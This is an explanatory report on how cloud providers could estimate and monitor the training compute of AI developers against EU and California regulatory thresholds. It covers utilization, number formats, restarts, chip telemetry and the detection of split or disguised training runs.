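Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many operations a customer or a job has used. The theoretical form needs only billing data, because the provider multiplies the assumed speed of the rented hardware by the time the customer had it. The empirical form uses readings from the hardware. For example, the provider can measure how active each core was and for how long, and multiply this by the core's peak speed. If it can't get readings from inside the machines, it can use power and network traffic to refine a rough estimate.

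The theoretical form, calculated at full peak speed, gives the customer's whole compute budget. No single job can use more than this, whatever the jobs were, because they all share the budget.

For the imaginary run, the ceiling is 1.5 × 10^26 operations at the H100's 16-bit peak. But the provider doesn't know which number format the developer used, so to get a safe ceiling it has to assume the 8-bit peak, which doubles the figure to 3.0 × 10^26. Both ceilings are above California's threshold of 10^26, although training the model took 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below it.

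A ceiling therefore proves very little unless it is below the threshold. With 2,000 H100s instead of 20,000, the safe ceiling after 88 days would be 3.0 × 10^25, so the provider could be sure that no training on those chips had reached 10^26. It could not be sure that the model's total training compute was below 10^26, because the model might have had earlier training somewhere else.

A provider can replace the full peak speed with a more realistic assumption, as Heim and colleagues do when they include an average utilization in the calculation. The result is then a best guess, and the true total may be higher. Their estimate that a 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs 60,000 H100s is one such guess. It implies a peak speed of about 630 trillion operations per second for each chip, well below the H100's 16-bit peak.

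| Assumed peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Assumed utilization | Operations by 60,000 H100s in 90 days | H100s needed for 10^26 in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 630 | 34% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 60,000 |
| 989 (16-bit) | 34% | 1.6 × 10^26 | 38,000 |
| 989 (16-bit) | 50% | 2.3 × 10^26 | 26,000 |
| 989 (16-bit) | 100% | 4.6 × 10^26 | 13,000 |
| 1,979 (8-bit) | 100% | 9.2 × 10^26 | 6,500 |

The billing record in every row shows 60,000 chips for 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours. The estimate varies by a factor of nine because it depends on two numbers that aren't on the bill. A provider might use the last column to decide which customers to look at. If it checked only customers with 60,000 H100s or more, it would miss a developer who reaches 10^26 with 40,000. Lowering the cutoff to 6,500 would catch every developer who reaches 10^26 by training on its H100s for 90 days, but the provider would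 also have to question customers whose models are far below the threshold.

Empirical readings can narrow the range. Heim and colleagues think these readings can be highly precise, but describe the result as an upper bound because the provider can't know whether every operation it measures contributed to a particular job. Some may be repeated calculations, which the EU does not count, or may belong to another job on the same chips.

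The paper concludes that compute accounting is "feasible" for large pretraining and inference jobs, with several possible methods. It bases this on the interviews, the documents and earlier research, but reports no trial comparing a provider's estimate of the compute used in a real training run with the developer's own count. The conclusion is convincing for the simpler task of finding the few customers who have enough chips to reach a threshold, but less convincing for deciding whether one of them has crossed it, especially if the customer rents bare machines or uses confidential computing. In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check developers' figures.

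## Why does the bill not show how efficiently the chips were used?

A cloud bill counts chip-hours, and a chip-hour costs the same whether the chip spends it multiplying or waiting. Suppose a provider leases 20,000 H100s to one developer for 90 days. The bill comes to 43 million chip-hours, and any of these totals could lie behind it:

| Share of peak speed | Operations with 16-bit numbers | Operations with 8-bit numbers |
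|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 7.7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 20% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |

At 40% of peak speed, the developer's training compute is below California's threshold of 10^26 operations if the job used 16-bit numbers and above it if the job used 8-bit numbers. To tell which figure in the table applies, the provider would need to know both the number format and the share of peak speed the job reached.

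### Where the speed goes

Peak speed is calculated rather than measured. An H100 has 132 processing units, and each can do 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle in its Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. These circuits run at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 989 trillion operations per second. This calculation appears in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* by Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), who work at NVIDIA and had access to the company's own clusters.

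A chip under heavy load slows below that clock speed to stay within its power and heat limits. When Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 multiply large 16-bit matrices continuously, its clock averaged 1.35 billion cycles per second, or 74% of the maximum. Even a chip that was never idle would therefore have lost about a quarter of its peak speed.

Some of a chip's processing units also handle communication between chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trains on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), up to 20 of each chip's units handled communication during training, or about 15% of them if the H800 has 132 units like the H100.

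A chip can also spend time waiting for numbers to arrive from its memory before it can multiply them. In pretraining, the chip processes many tokens at once and uses each parameter many times after loading it, so the loading matters less. When a finished model writes text, it produces one token at a time for each user, and the chip may load billions of parameters to do very little arithmetic with each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible range for utilization of below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software.

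A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so chips also wait for each other. Meta split the layers of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters that it released in 2024, among 16 groups of chips that work like an assembly line. At the start of each training step, the last group has nothing to do until some data has passed through the other fifteen. At the end, the groups go idle again one by one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the idle time, relative to the working time, as

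idle time = (P − 1) ÷ (V × M)

where P is the number of groups, M is the number of portions into which the developer cuts each step's data, and V is the number of separate blocks of layers that each group holds. With 16 groups, 16 portions and one block each, the chips would be idle for almost as long as they work (15/16). With four smaller blocks each, the idle time falls to 23% of the working time, at the price of more traffic between the groups.

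The formula also helps explain why bigger clusters tend to be less efficient. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, it kept the total amount of text per step the same, so each copy of the model had half as much text to cut into portions. Utilization dropped from 43% to 41%.

Ordinary software faults can reduce efficiency by far more than that. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model that was training on 256 H100s at suspiciously low efficiency. Somebody had left a debugging option on, which made the chips check every exchange of data over a slow connection. Turning it off raised efficiency by a factor of 2.5. The lab would have paid the same hourly price before and after the fix.

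### Failures and restarts

Published utilization figures usually cover only the time when a job is running. Large jobs stop often, because the chips depend on each other and a single fault can halt thousands of them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Meta still kept the job training more than 90% of the time.

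Reflection AI published an unusually detailed account of how restarts slow training. Its model Beam pretrained for 21.9 days on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300s, a newer chip than the H100, and the job had to recover 103 times. After an interruption, the job typically took about ten minutes to complete its next training step and another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before regaining full speed. Each restart also lost the work done since the job last saved its progress.

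Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that the final model retains. (The cluster was doing other work for 1.7 of those days.) The share rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps, after engineers had fixed several causes of failure. Other developers' results vary widely. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, kept a cluster of 9,600 chips productive for 97% of three months, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes an older run that should have taken about 25 days at its measured utilization but took about 57.

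A customer who has reserved the chips also pays for the hours in which the job makes no lasting progress. To calculate the number of operations from a bill, one therefore has to multiply the billed chip-hours by the chips' peak speed, by their utilization while the job runs, and by the share of time in which the job makes lasting progress.

### Three measures called utilization

People who say that a cluster is at "90% utilization" may mean something quite different from the utilization in the hardware formula. Here is how one job could score on the three common measures:

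| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "GPU utilization" on a monitoring dashboard | Time in which the chip is busy | 95% |
| Hardware FLOP utilization | All operations the chip executes, as a share of peak | 40% |
| Model FLOP utilization | Only operations the model needs, as a share of peak | 30% |

The dashboard figure is the easiest to get but the least useful for counting operations. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* points out that the figure can stay high while model FLOP utilization falls, because a chip that is mostly moving data still registers as busy. The cloud provider CoreWeave makes the same complaint about standard dashboards in a marketing page, *Where AI Model Training ROI Is Decided*. The page puts the industry's average model FLOP utilization at 35–45% for pretraining and fine-tuning. CoreWeave sells a remedy for low efficiency, but has no obvious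 reason to exaggerate the usefulness of a dashboard its own customers see.

The other two measures differ because of recomputation, which means repeating arithmetic to save memory. The software mostly repeats the forward pass, because the backward pass needs its intermediate results. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips execute eight operations per parameter per token instead of the six that training requires. In the imaginary run, the chips would execute 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model whose training compute is 6 × 10^25.

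*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example with a bigger gap, in which a developer declares a run of 10^25 operations but the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. Repeating the forward pass once would bring the total to only 1.33 × 10^25, so the developer would have to repeat other work as well.

A provider can't deduct a quarter from every estimate, because developers recompute only when they need to free memory. Meta avoided recomputation when training Llama on sequences of 8,000 tokens. Reflection AI also avoided it in Beam's pretraining, but recomputed everything in reinforcement learning, where the sequences were much longer.

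Specialists disagree on which utilization figure is right. Pedersen and colleagues describe a video-generating model whose developers reported 26% utilization, while readings from the chips gave 34%. The developers had left recomputation out of their formula, and including it raised their figure to 33%. Pedersen and colleagues treat the omission as a mistake. For a compute threshold, however, 26% was the better figure, because the European Commission does not count recomputed operations as training compute.

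### Half the bits, twice the peak

A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers can, with some redesign, multiply two pairs of 8-bit numbers in the same time, so the H100's peak doubles from 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits to 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can also multiply 4-bit numbers, which doubles the peak again. A provider that rents out Blackwell chips and doesn't know which number format was used has to set its safe ceiling at four times the 16-bit peak.

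Real chips come fairly close to these ratios when they only multiply matrices. Pedersen and colleagues measured 8-bit multiplication on a GB200, a Blackwell chip, at 1.8 times the 16-bit speed and 4-bit multiplication at 3.4 times.

Whole training jobs gain less from smaller number formats. In another of their cases, a language model was training on 6,144 GB200s with a mixture of 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. When the engineers sometimes switched to 16-bit numbers alone to look for faults, the job ran at roughly the same speed. Its utilization rose only because utilization is measured against the chips' peak speed, which is lower for 16-bit numbers. Evidently the chips had been waiting for something else, so the job hadn't benefited from the extra speed of the smaller formats. The 8-bit column in the table at the start of this section therefore shows what is possible, but a job that gets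 40% of the 16-bit peak won't necessarily get 40% of the 8-bit peak.

Mixing number formats also makes the peak harder to determine. Suppose an H100 does half of a job's operations with 16-bit numbers and half with 8-bit numbers. Its combined peak is about 1,320 trillion operations per second, somewhat below the midpoint of the two peaks, because the 16-bit half takes longer. Calculating this requires knowing how many operations the job does in each format, which depends on the customer's code.

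### Three published runs

Developers sometimes publish enough about a model for outsiders to compare the operations with the chip-hours. The two older examples here are 2024 models that are no longer near the frontier, but they are useful because their developers disclosed so much.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta reports that each chip performed 380 to 430 trillion useful operations per second, depending on the stage of training, which is 38–43% of the H100's 16-bit peak. At those speeds, the run would take 25 to 28 million chip-hours. If interruptions took up a tenth of the total time, the run would take 27 to 31 million chip-hours, and the utilization calculated from that total would be 35–39%. Meta used its own clusters, but a cloud provider would have billed for the larger total. An outsider who combined that bill with Meta's 38–43% would have overestimated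 the number of operations by up to about a tenth.

The hours are also easy to get wrong. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* describes the whole run as 16,384 H100s over 54 days. That would be only 21 million chip-hours and imply 50% utilization, more than Meta reports for any stage. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* calls the 54 days a period of pretraining, which fits the arithmetic better.

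DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens and 2.664 million H800 hours. By the model formula, pretraining took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Each chip therefore delivered about 343 trillion useful operations per second. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* says the H800 differs from the H100 in its links and its 64-bit arithmetic, neither of which changes the 16-bit or 8-bit peak. The run reached 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic but not all of it, so utilization based on the actual mixture would be between those two figures.

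(These hours may not be a full bill either. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and 14.8 times 180,000 is exactly 2.664 million. It looks as though DeepSeek multiplied a typical speed by the number of tokens, in which case any interruptions would be missing.)

Someone who had only this bill and assumed 40% utilization would estimate 3.8 × 10^24 operations with the 16-bit peak and 7.6 × 10^24 with the 8-bit peak. The 16-bit estimate is much more accurate, even though DeepSeek trained with 8-bit numbers. One reason is that DeepSeek's method of keeping 8-bit numbers accurate requires frequent rescaling, which requires the chip to move partial results out of the Tensor Cores and into slower circuits.

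The same guess is far off for Beam, the most recent of the three. Pretraining took 3.2 million chip-hours and 3.3 × 10^24 operations, almost the same number of operations as DeepSeek-V3. Reflection AI used 16-bit numbers for most of the work and gives the chip's 16-bit peak as 2,250 trillion operations per second. Beam's pretraining reached only 13% of that peak.

Reflection AI's figures account for most of the loss. Utilization was 21% when the job ran smoothly and 18% with the slow periods after restarts included. Multiplying 18% by the 77% of time that produced lasting progress gives an overall figure of 14%. A provider that assumed 40% utilization would have estimated 1.05 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, just over the European Union's threshold, but the real figure was a third of that.

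| Pretraining run | Chip | Operations | Chip-hours | Useful operations per chip per second | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 27–31 million, if a tenth of the time was lost | 340–390 trillion | 35–39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.7 million | 343 trillion | 35% |
| Beam | GB300 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.2 million | 287 trillion | 13% |

The 34% that Heim and colleagues assumed in 2024 closely fits the first two runs, but it is more than 2.5 times the actual figure for Beam. Each GB300 in the Beam run did less useful work per hour than each of the older chips in the first two runs, even though a GB300's 16-bit peak is more than twice that of an H100.

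The number of chips on the bill might also differ from the number in the training job. Reflection AI used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less urgent work until they were needed. Its 6,144 chips would have occupied 96 racks, so a provider that rents out whole racks would have billed for 6,912 chips.

Beam isn't the only case of low utilization. NVIDIA reviewed a group of its own clusters over two weeks and found average utilization of about 20%, though it had figures for only about a fifth of the work. Pedersen and colleagues also examined 608 H100 training jobs from 2025, which averaged 25%. The nine largest, on 5,888 chips each, averaged 14%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a much higher figure, 55%, for a ByteDance model on 12,288 chips. Epoch AI's range of 30–50% may still be reasonable for well-tuned pretraining of dense models, but a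 provider that applied it to every large customer would often be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Reinforcement learning

With reinforcement learning, efficiency is even harder to judge from the bill, because most of the chips in such a job generate the model's attempts at its tasks, which people don't normally call training. A smaller group of chips then updates the parameters. In Beam's case, about 80% of the job's hardware was generating text.

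The utilization that developers report for this stage often covers only the smaller group of chips. *Planner-R1* (2025) explains that VERL, a reinforcement learning software package, calculates utilization only for the periods when the chips are updating the model, not when they are generating text. *ThunderSync* (2026) calculates it over the full length of each step, including the time the updating chips spend waiting for new attempts, but also leaves out the chips that generate those attempts.

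A hypothetical job uses 1,000 chips, 200 of which update the model. Those 200 run at 40% of peak for half of each step and wait for the other half. Their utilization is 40% by VERL's method and 20% by *ThunderSync*'s. The bill covers all 1,000 chips, and the updates use only 4% of their combined peak. Generating tokens takes a third as many operations as learning from them, so including generation brings the total to a little over 5%. The total would be higher if the developer also generated many attempts that it threw away without learning from them.

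This uncertainty can make it impossible to tell whether a model is over a threshold. Beam's reinforcement learning used about 7 million chip-hours, which could have produced at most 5.7 × 10^25 operations at the 16-bit peak. Pretraining and reinforcement learning together would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 if the chips averaged more than about 12% of peak during reinforcement learning, even without counting the shorter training stage in between. Reflection AI's published utilization figures cover the earlier stages but not reinforcement learning. The company has disclosed the number of chips, the hours, the parameters and the pretraining tokens, but an outsider can't work out from these whether Beam is over the threshold.

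### What a provider could read from the chips

A provider that is able and willing to take readings inside its machines can do considerably better than the bill. NVIDIA's chips record the share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are working, and they also report their current clock speed. Pedersen and colleagues multiply the two:

share of peak = share of cycles in use × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

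If the Tensor Cores are active in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, the chip is at 40% of peak. This calculation requires no access to the customer's code. It leaves out arithmetic done outside the Tensor Cores, which is only about 0.2% of the operations in a typical language-model layer.

In controlled tests, the result was usually within one to three percentage points of the true figure. It was less accurate on the 608 real jobs, differing from the developers' own figures by six points on average. However, the average gap was under five points for every group of jobs with 768 chips or more.

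Developers' mistakes caused some of the largest gaps. One mixture-of-experts job on 288 chips had a reported utilization of 54%, which made it look like one of the best on the cluster, but the chip readings came to 26%. The training software's calculation used larger matrices than the experts did, so it counted about three times too many operations. With the correct sizes, the reported figure dropped to 18%. A developer that used the same software to check itself against a compute threshold would have overstated its total by almost 200%, compared with the 30% error that the European Commission allows.

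Chip readings can therefore expose a developer's mistakes, but the provider can't use them alone to count operations. The main obstacle is again the number format. The chip records how many cycles the Tensor Cores are in use, not how many operations they complete, and an 8-bit job completes twice as many operations per cycle as a 16-bit one. A reading of 40% means 40% of the peak for the format in use. Pedersen and colleagues counted operations separately for each format in their laboratory tests, but they used a profiling tool that someone has to attach to each job and that slows the job down.

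The readings also include work that the model doesn't need, the largest part of which is recomputation. Padding adds less, typically 2–3% for large matrices of convenient sizes. It occurs because the chip multiplies matrices in blocks of fixed size and fills incomplete blocks with zeros.

Suppose the provider of the 20,000 H100s measures an average utilization of 40% over the 90 days. The chips executed 6.2 × 10^25 operations if the job used 16-bit numbers, or 1.2 × 10^26 if it used 8-bit numbers. If a quarter of those operations were recomputation, the useful totals fall to 4.6 × 10^25 and 9.2 × 10^25. The possible range is now much narrower than the ceiling of 3.1 × 10^26 allowed, but it still includes California's threshold.

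A lower reading, below about 32%, would have shown that these chips couldn't have reached 10^26 operations in 90 days in either format. To prove that they did reach it, without knowing the format or the amount of recomputation, the provider would need a reading of about 87%, which is higher than an H100's clock speed allows under heavy load. On a lease of this size, the provider can therefore use the readings to rule out that a customer crossed the threshold, but not to prove it.

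## Can the provider know the total before training ends?

The provider of the 20,000 H100s can tell from chip readings how heavily its customer's job is using them, but not when the customer will stop. By day 15 of the imaginary run, the developer has long since planned to train on 20 trillion tokens, but the provider has only two weeks of records showing a busy cluster.

The timing matters because providers can cut off a customer's access. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could pause a run that uses more compute than a regulator has approved. Cutting off access after the run has ended does little, because the developer has the finished parameters and can take them elsewhere.

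### The customer decides how long a run lasts

A developer normally chooses the number of training tokens in advance but can change it during training. The developer can add more text if the model is still improving near the end, or stop early if the results are poor.

Training software also regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. The developer can load a checkpoint a month later and continue training on the same chips or another company's. At 16 bits per number, the imaginary model's 500 billion parameters take up one terabyte, and the extra numbers the software needs to resume training make the checkpoint several times larger. A provider that meters outgoing data could notice a transfer of that size without knowing what was in it.

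The count may also continue after pretraining, because California and the EU both include later training, such as Beam's four weeks of reinforcement learning. When a customer returns its chips, the provider doesn't know whether the model is finished.

A longer lease doesn't always mean a larger total, because a customer who asks for another month may be making up time lost to repeated crashes rather than extending the training.

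Customers also use their chips for more than one job. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that development involves repeated refinement, so a customer's total use could be two to four times the training compute. For the imaginary developer, that would mean between 1.2 × 10^26 and 2.4 × 10^26 operations. Even a provider that counted every operation correctly would then see the customer pass California's threshold of 10^26, although the model took only 6 × 10^25.

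### Possible, actual and final use

"How much compute has this customer used?" can mean three different things, and the provider needs more information for each one than for the one before:

| Question | What the provider needs | Answer on day 15 |
|---|---|---|
| How much could the customer have used so far? | Chip-hours and peak speed | At most 2.6 × 10^25 at the 16-bit peak, or 5.1 × 10^25 at the 8-bit peak |
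| How much has it used so far? | Also the utilization and the number format | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| How much will it have used at the end? | Also the remaining time, and the utilization during that time | 6.0 × 10^25 |

A provider with only billing records can work out possible use and update the figure every hour. Here is how possible and actual use grow over the imaginary run, in units of 10^25 operations. The EU's threshold is 1 in these units and California's is 10.

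| Day | Possible use, 8-bit peak | Possible use, 16-bit peak | Actual use (40% of 16-bit peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 15 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 10.3 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 59 | 20.2 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| 88 | 30.1 | 15.0 | 6.0 |

If the provider counts compute at the full 16-bit peak, the customer could have passed 10^25 on day 6 and 10^26 on day 59. If the provider can't rule out 8-bit numbers, those dates move up to day 3 and day 30. The customer actually passes 10^25 on day 15 and stops on day 88 without reaching 10^26.

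So a provider that reports customers as soon as they could have crossed a threshold would report them nine to twelve days too early for the EU threshold, and would wrongly report them for California's, which they never cross.

### False alarms and late reports

The provider could avoid that false alarm by assuming a more realistic speed, but it could then miss a customer that does pass 10^26. Suppose another customer's job runs on 20,000 H100s at 50% of the 16-bit peak for 130 days. Its bill is identical to the imaginary developer's until day 88, and it passes 10^26 on day 118.

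| Speed the provider assumes | Day of the alert for 10^26 | Customer at 40%, stops on day 88 | Customer at 50%, stops on day 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 8-bit peak | 30 | False alarm | Twelve weeks' warning |
| Full 16-bit peak | 59 | False alarm | Eight weeks' warning |
| 50% of 16-bit peak | 118 | No alarm | Alarm on the right day |
| 40% of 16-bit peak | 147 | No alarm | No alarm, because the run is already over |

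The 50% assumption works for both of these customers only because one of them happens to run at 50%. A developer that got 35% of the 8-bit peak would pass 10^26 on day 84, more than a month before that alert.

Only the assumption of full 8-bit speed guarantees that no H100 customer crosses the threshold before the alert, but it also produces the most false alarms. Better chip readings reduce the problem because the provider no longer has to assume the utilization and number format. But to warn a regulator in advance, the provider still has to guess how long the customer will continue.

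### What the end of training reveals

It's tempting to conclude that the total stays hidden until training ends. That is right about the duration and wrong about nearly everything else.

Once the customer returns the chips, the bill shows the exact number of chip-hours, and the ceiling stops rising. But on day 88 the bill contains no more information about utilization than it did on day 1, so a provider without readings from inside its machines learns nothing about utilization by waiting. With those readings, it could have measured utilization in the first week.

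For the first 29 days, even the 8-bit ceiling is below 10^26, so the provider can also be certain that its chips have not taken any model past California's threshold. From day 30, it can no longer rule this out from its billing records.

A provider with good readings could also try to project the final total. Suppose it knows on day 15 that the job uses 16-bit numbers at 40% of peak, and that the customer has reserved the chips for 90 days. Assuming nothing changes, it would project a total of 6.2 × 10^25, which is very close to the actual figure.

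That projection assumes that the customer uses the whole lease for one model and doesn't extend it. It also assumes that efficiency stays steady, which isn't a safe assumption. Beam's pretraining lost much less time near the end than earlier, so a projection from the troubled early weeks would have been too low.

### Are chip-hours enough?

Egan and Heim are more optimistic about what providers can know. They proposed that the US government require cloud providers to verify the identity of customers above a compute threshold, as banks do with theirs. As of June 2026, American providers had no binding obligation to do this, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Egan and Heim wrote that the accumulated total is "easily identifiable by the compute provider" because cloud companies charge for chips by the hour. They added that many contracts would specify the amount of compute at the outset.

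On the day both sides sign, the provider can calculate the most compute the customer could use over the whole lease, but not how much it will actually use, because the provider doesn't yet know the utilization. The contract also sets only a number of chips and a period, which the customer can use to train one model or ten.

Egan and Heim are more cautious in their own appendix, where they describe the total as dynamic and "not pre-defined" and concede that identifying in advance which customers will cross a threshold is challenging. Their practical answer relies on how people buy computing at this scale. An order for thousands of scarce chips on one fast network costs tens of millions of dollars and usually requires a request in advance and negotiations with a sales team. The provider therefore knows about its very large orders, even if it can't tell which of them will cross 10^26.

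Egan and Heim also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. If so, a rough estimate would usually be good enough, as long as the gap between small and large customers was wider than the error in the estimate. The imaginary developer's 8-bit ceiling is five times its actual use. For a job like Beam's pretraining, on chips that can also multiply 4-bit numbers, a safe ceiling would be about thirty times the actual figure, so a customer could be far below the threshold and still look capable of crossing it.

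Some models fall in between. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is at 38% of California's threshold, and Beam could be on either side of the EU's. In 2023, Egan and Heim suggested a threshold at the level of GPT-4, which only a handful of models would have reached, but they expected more models to reach it over time.

*Strategies and Detection Gaps in a Game-Theoretic Model of Compute Governance* (Moon and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that providers might fail to detect training if they monitor only operation thresholds. The study uses game theory, the mathematics of parties who each choose their best strategy in view of the others' choices. In an example Ansari gives from the model, a developer could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM, an older language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, by splitting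 it into 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each.

The two papers disagree less than it seems. Egan and Heim say that chip-hours are easy to count, while RAND models a customer who knows the threshold and keeps every account below it. Egan and Heim also foresaw this evasion, and compare it to "structuring" in banking, where people split up payments to avoid the reports banks must file on any over $10,000. The main difficulty is that an alarm tied to accumulated operations goes off late even when the customer is honest, and a dishonest customer may never trigger it.

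### Alerts at a fraction of the threshold

The simplest early warning is an alert before the customer reaches the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest alerts at 50% and 80%, for example. At the threshold itself, a customer who still hadn't passed the identity checks would lose access. On the imaginary cluster, the alerts would come on these days:

| Share of threshold | EU (10^25), counted at full 16-bit peak | EU, counted at the true 40% | California (10^26), counted at full 16-bit peak | California, counted at the true 40% |
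|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Day 3 | Day 8 | Day 30 | Day 74 |
| 80% | Day 5 | Day 12 | Day 47 | Never |
| 100% | Day 6 | Day 15 | Day 59 | Never |

For the EU's threshold, the 80% alert gives one to three days' notice. That might be enough time to check a customer's identity, but hardly enough to examine a developer's safety measures. (The developer's own two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission starts with its estimate, before day 1.) On 100,000 chips at the same utilization, going from zero to 10^25 operations takes only three days. A regulator is more interested in the time remaining than in the percentage of operations remaining, and the same percentage leaves less time as clusters grow.

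If the provider counts at the true 40%, the imaginary developer sets off the 50% alert for California's threshold on day 74 and stops training two weeks later. The alert does little harm if the provider only asks how long the customer plans to continue. But if the provider reports the customer to the government, it is a false alarm, because the customer was never going to cross the threshold.

### Alerts on the rate of use

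An alert can also depend on computing speed. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate operations per second as well as total operations, because a customer might train a model in stages, switching accounts or providers between them.

Suppose the developer rents 20,000 H100s from ten providers in turn, for 15 days each, and carries a checkpoint from one to the next. At 40% utilization, training uses just over 10^26 operations in total. Each provider, counting at the full 16-bit peak, calculates that the customer could have used at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations, which is too few to trigger an alert set at 50% of 10^26. But each can still see on the first day that the customer has enough chips to reach 10^26 within two months at that peak rate.

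Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, turn this idea into a procedure. It starts with individual jobs:

1. The provider asks the customer what the job is. If the customer says it is training, the provider accepts the answer.
2. Otherwise, the provider compares three figures with preset limits: the job's total operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. The total and the rate are theoretical values, based on the hardware.
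3. If all three figures reach their limits, the provider classifies the job as training. If one or two do, it classifies the job as "potentially training".

Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations for a single job, a hundredth of a legal threshold of 10^26, because several smaller jobs may add up to one large run. The imaginary cluster could reach that limit in 14 hours.

The procedure then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, including those submitted but not yet started. It combines jobs that run one after another, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If any combination reaches the legal threshold or the limit on operations per second, someone inspects the customer.

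This design relies mainly on the rate limit. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer won't accept a run longer than about 18 months, and that a typical run takes about 100 days. They set the limit so low that a customer who stays below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model, by which time the model would be out of date.

For 10^26 operations in three years, that comes to about 10^18 operations per second, the 16-bit peak of about 1,070 H100s. The cluster reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 was about a hundred times higher. The imaginary customer, with 20,000 chips, would be an obvious candidate for inspection before its job started.

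To stay below both the rate limit and the limit of 10^24 per job, a developer could rent at most 1,070 H100s for about 11 days at a time. At 40% utilization, it would need about 250 such leases to reach 10^26, which would take seven and a half years if run one after another. It could run many at once, but the jobs would then have to exchange data, which the procedure also checks for. BLOOM's 58 pieces would be under both limits, but BLOOM was about 170 times below the legal threshold these limits are meant to protect.

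Disguising the job doesn't get around the limits either. As Seferis and Fist point out, a customer can add fake activity to make training look like something else, but can't remove the operations that training needs.

This approach produces many false alarms. At the rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour that Heim and Koessler assume, 1,070 chips cost about $17 million a year, and a company can easily spend that much on serving finished models to its users. Seferis and Fist openly accept the false alarms. They would rather inspect some customers unnecessarily than miss a dangerous run, and they think this is tolerable because only a few companies can afford frontier training. But many more companies can afford to rent a thousand chips than can afford 10^26 operations.

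In 2024, Heim and colleagues, including Fist, were more worried about false alarms. They warned that even a 5% error rate in identifying types of jobs could be too high in practice, given what might happen to a customer wrongly reported to a regulator.

A higher rate limit would catch fewer innocent customers. A developer that trains with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilization and wants to finish within 18 months needs about 5,300 H100s for 10^26 operations, so a limit of 5,000 would catch it. But a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers at 35% utilization needs only about 3,100, so the limit would miss it. Choosing a rate limit therefore requires the same guess about efficiency as choosing an alert date.

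Seferis and Fist support their design with arguments about each kind of evasion but not with a trial on real customer records, so it is unclear how many customers it would flag in practice.

### Knowing when training began

Alerts based on rented hardware don't show whether a customer is training a model or serving a finished one to users. If a customer spends the first two months of a lease serving users and then starts training, the provider should start counting in the third month.

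Power consumption could show the date training started. Like network traffic, a data centre's power use rises and falls with each training step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even when its pace drifts. In simulations with a meter taking at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that operators had declared as inference, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The simulated operators did nothing else to hide the training.

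Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways of hiding it. Only one worked, which was to vary the work in each step by an extreme amount. In its strongest form, it hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, however, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a lower false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. A day is a small part of a three-month run, so here a provider can have fewer false alarms without reporting much later.

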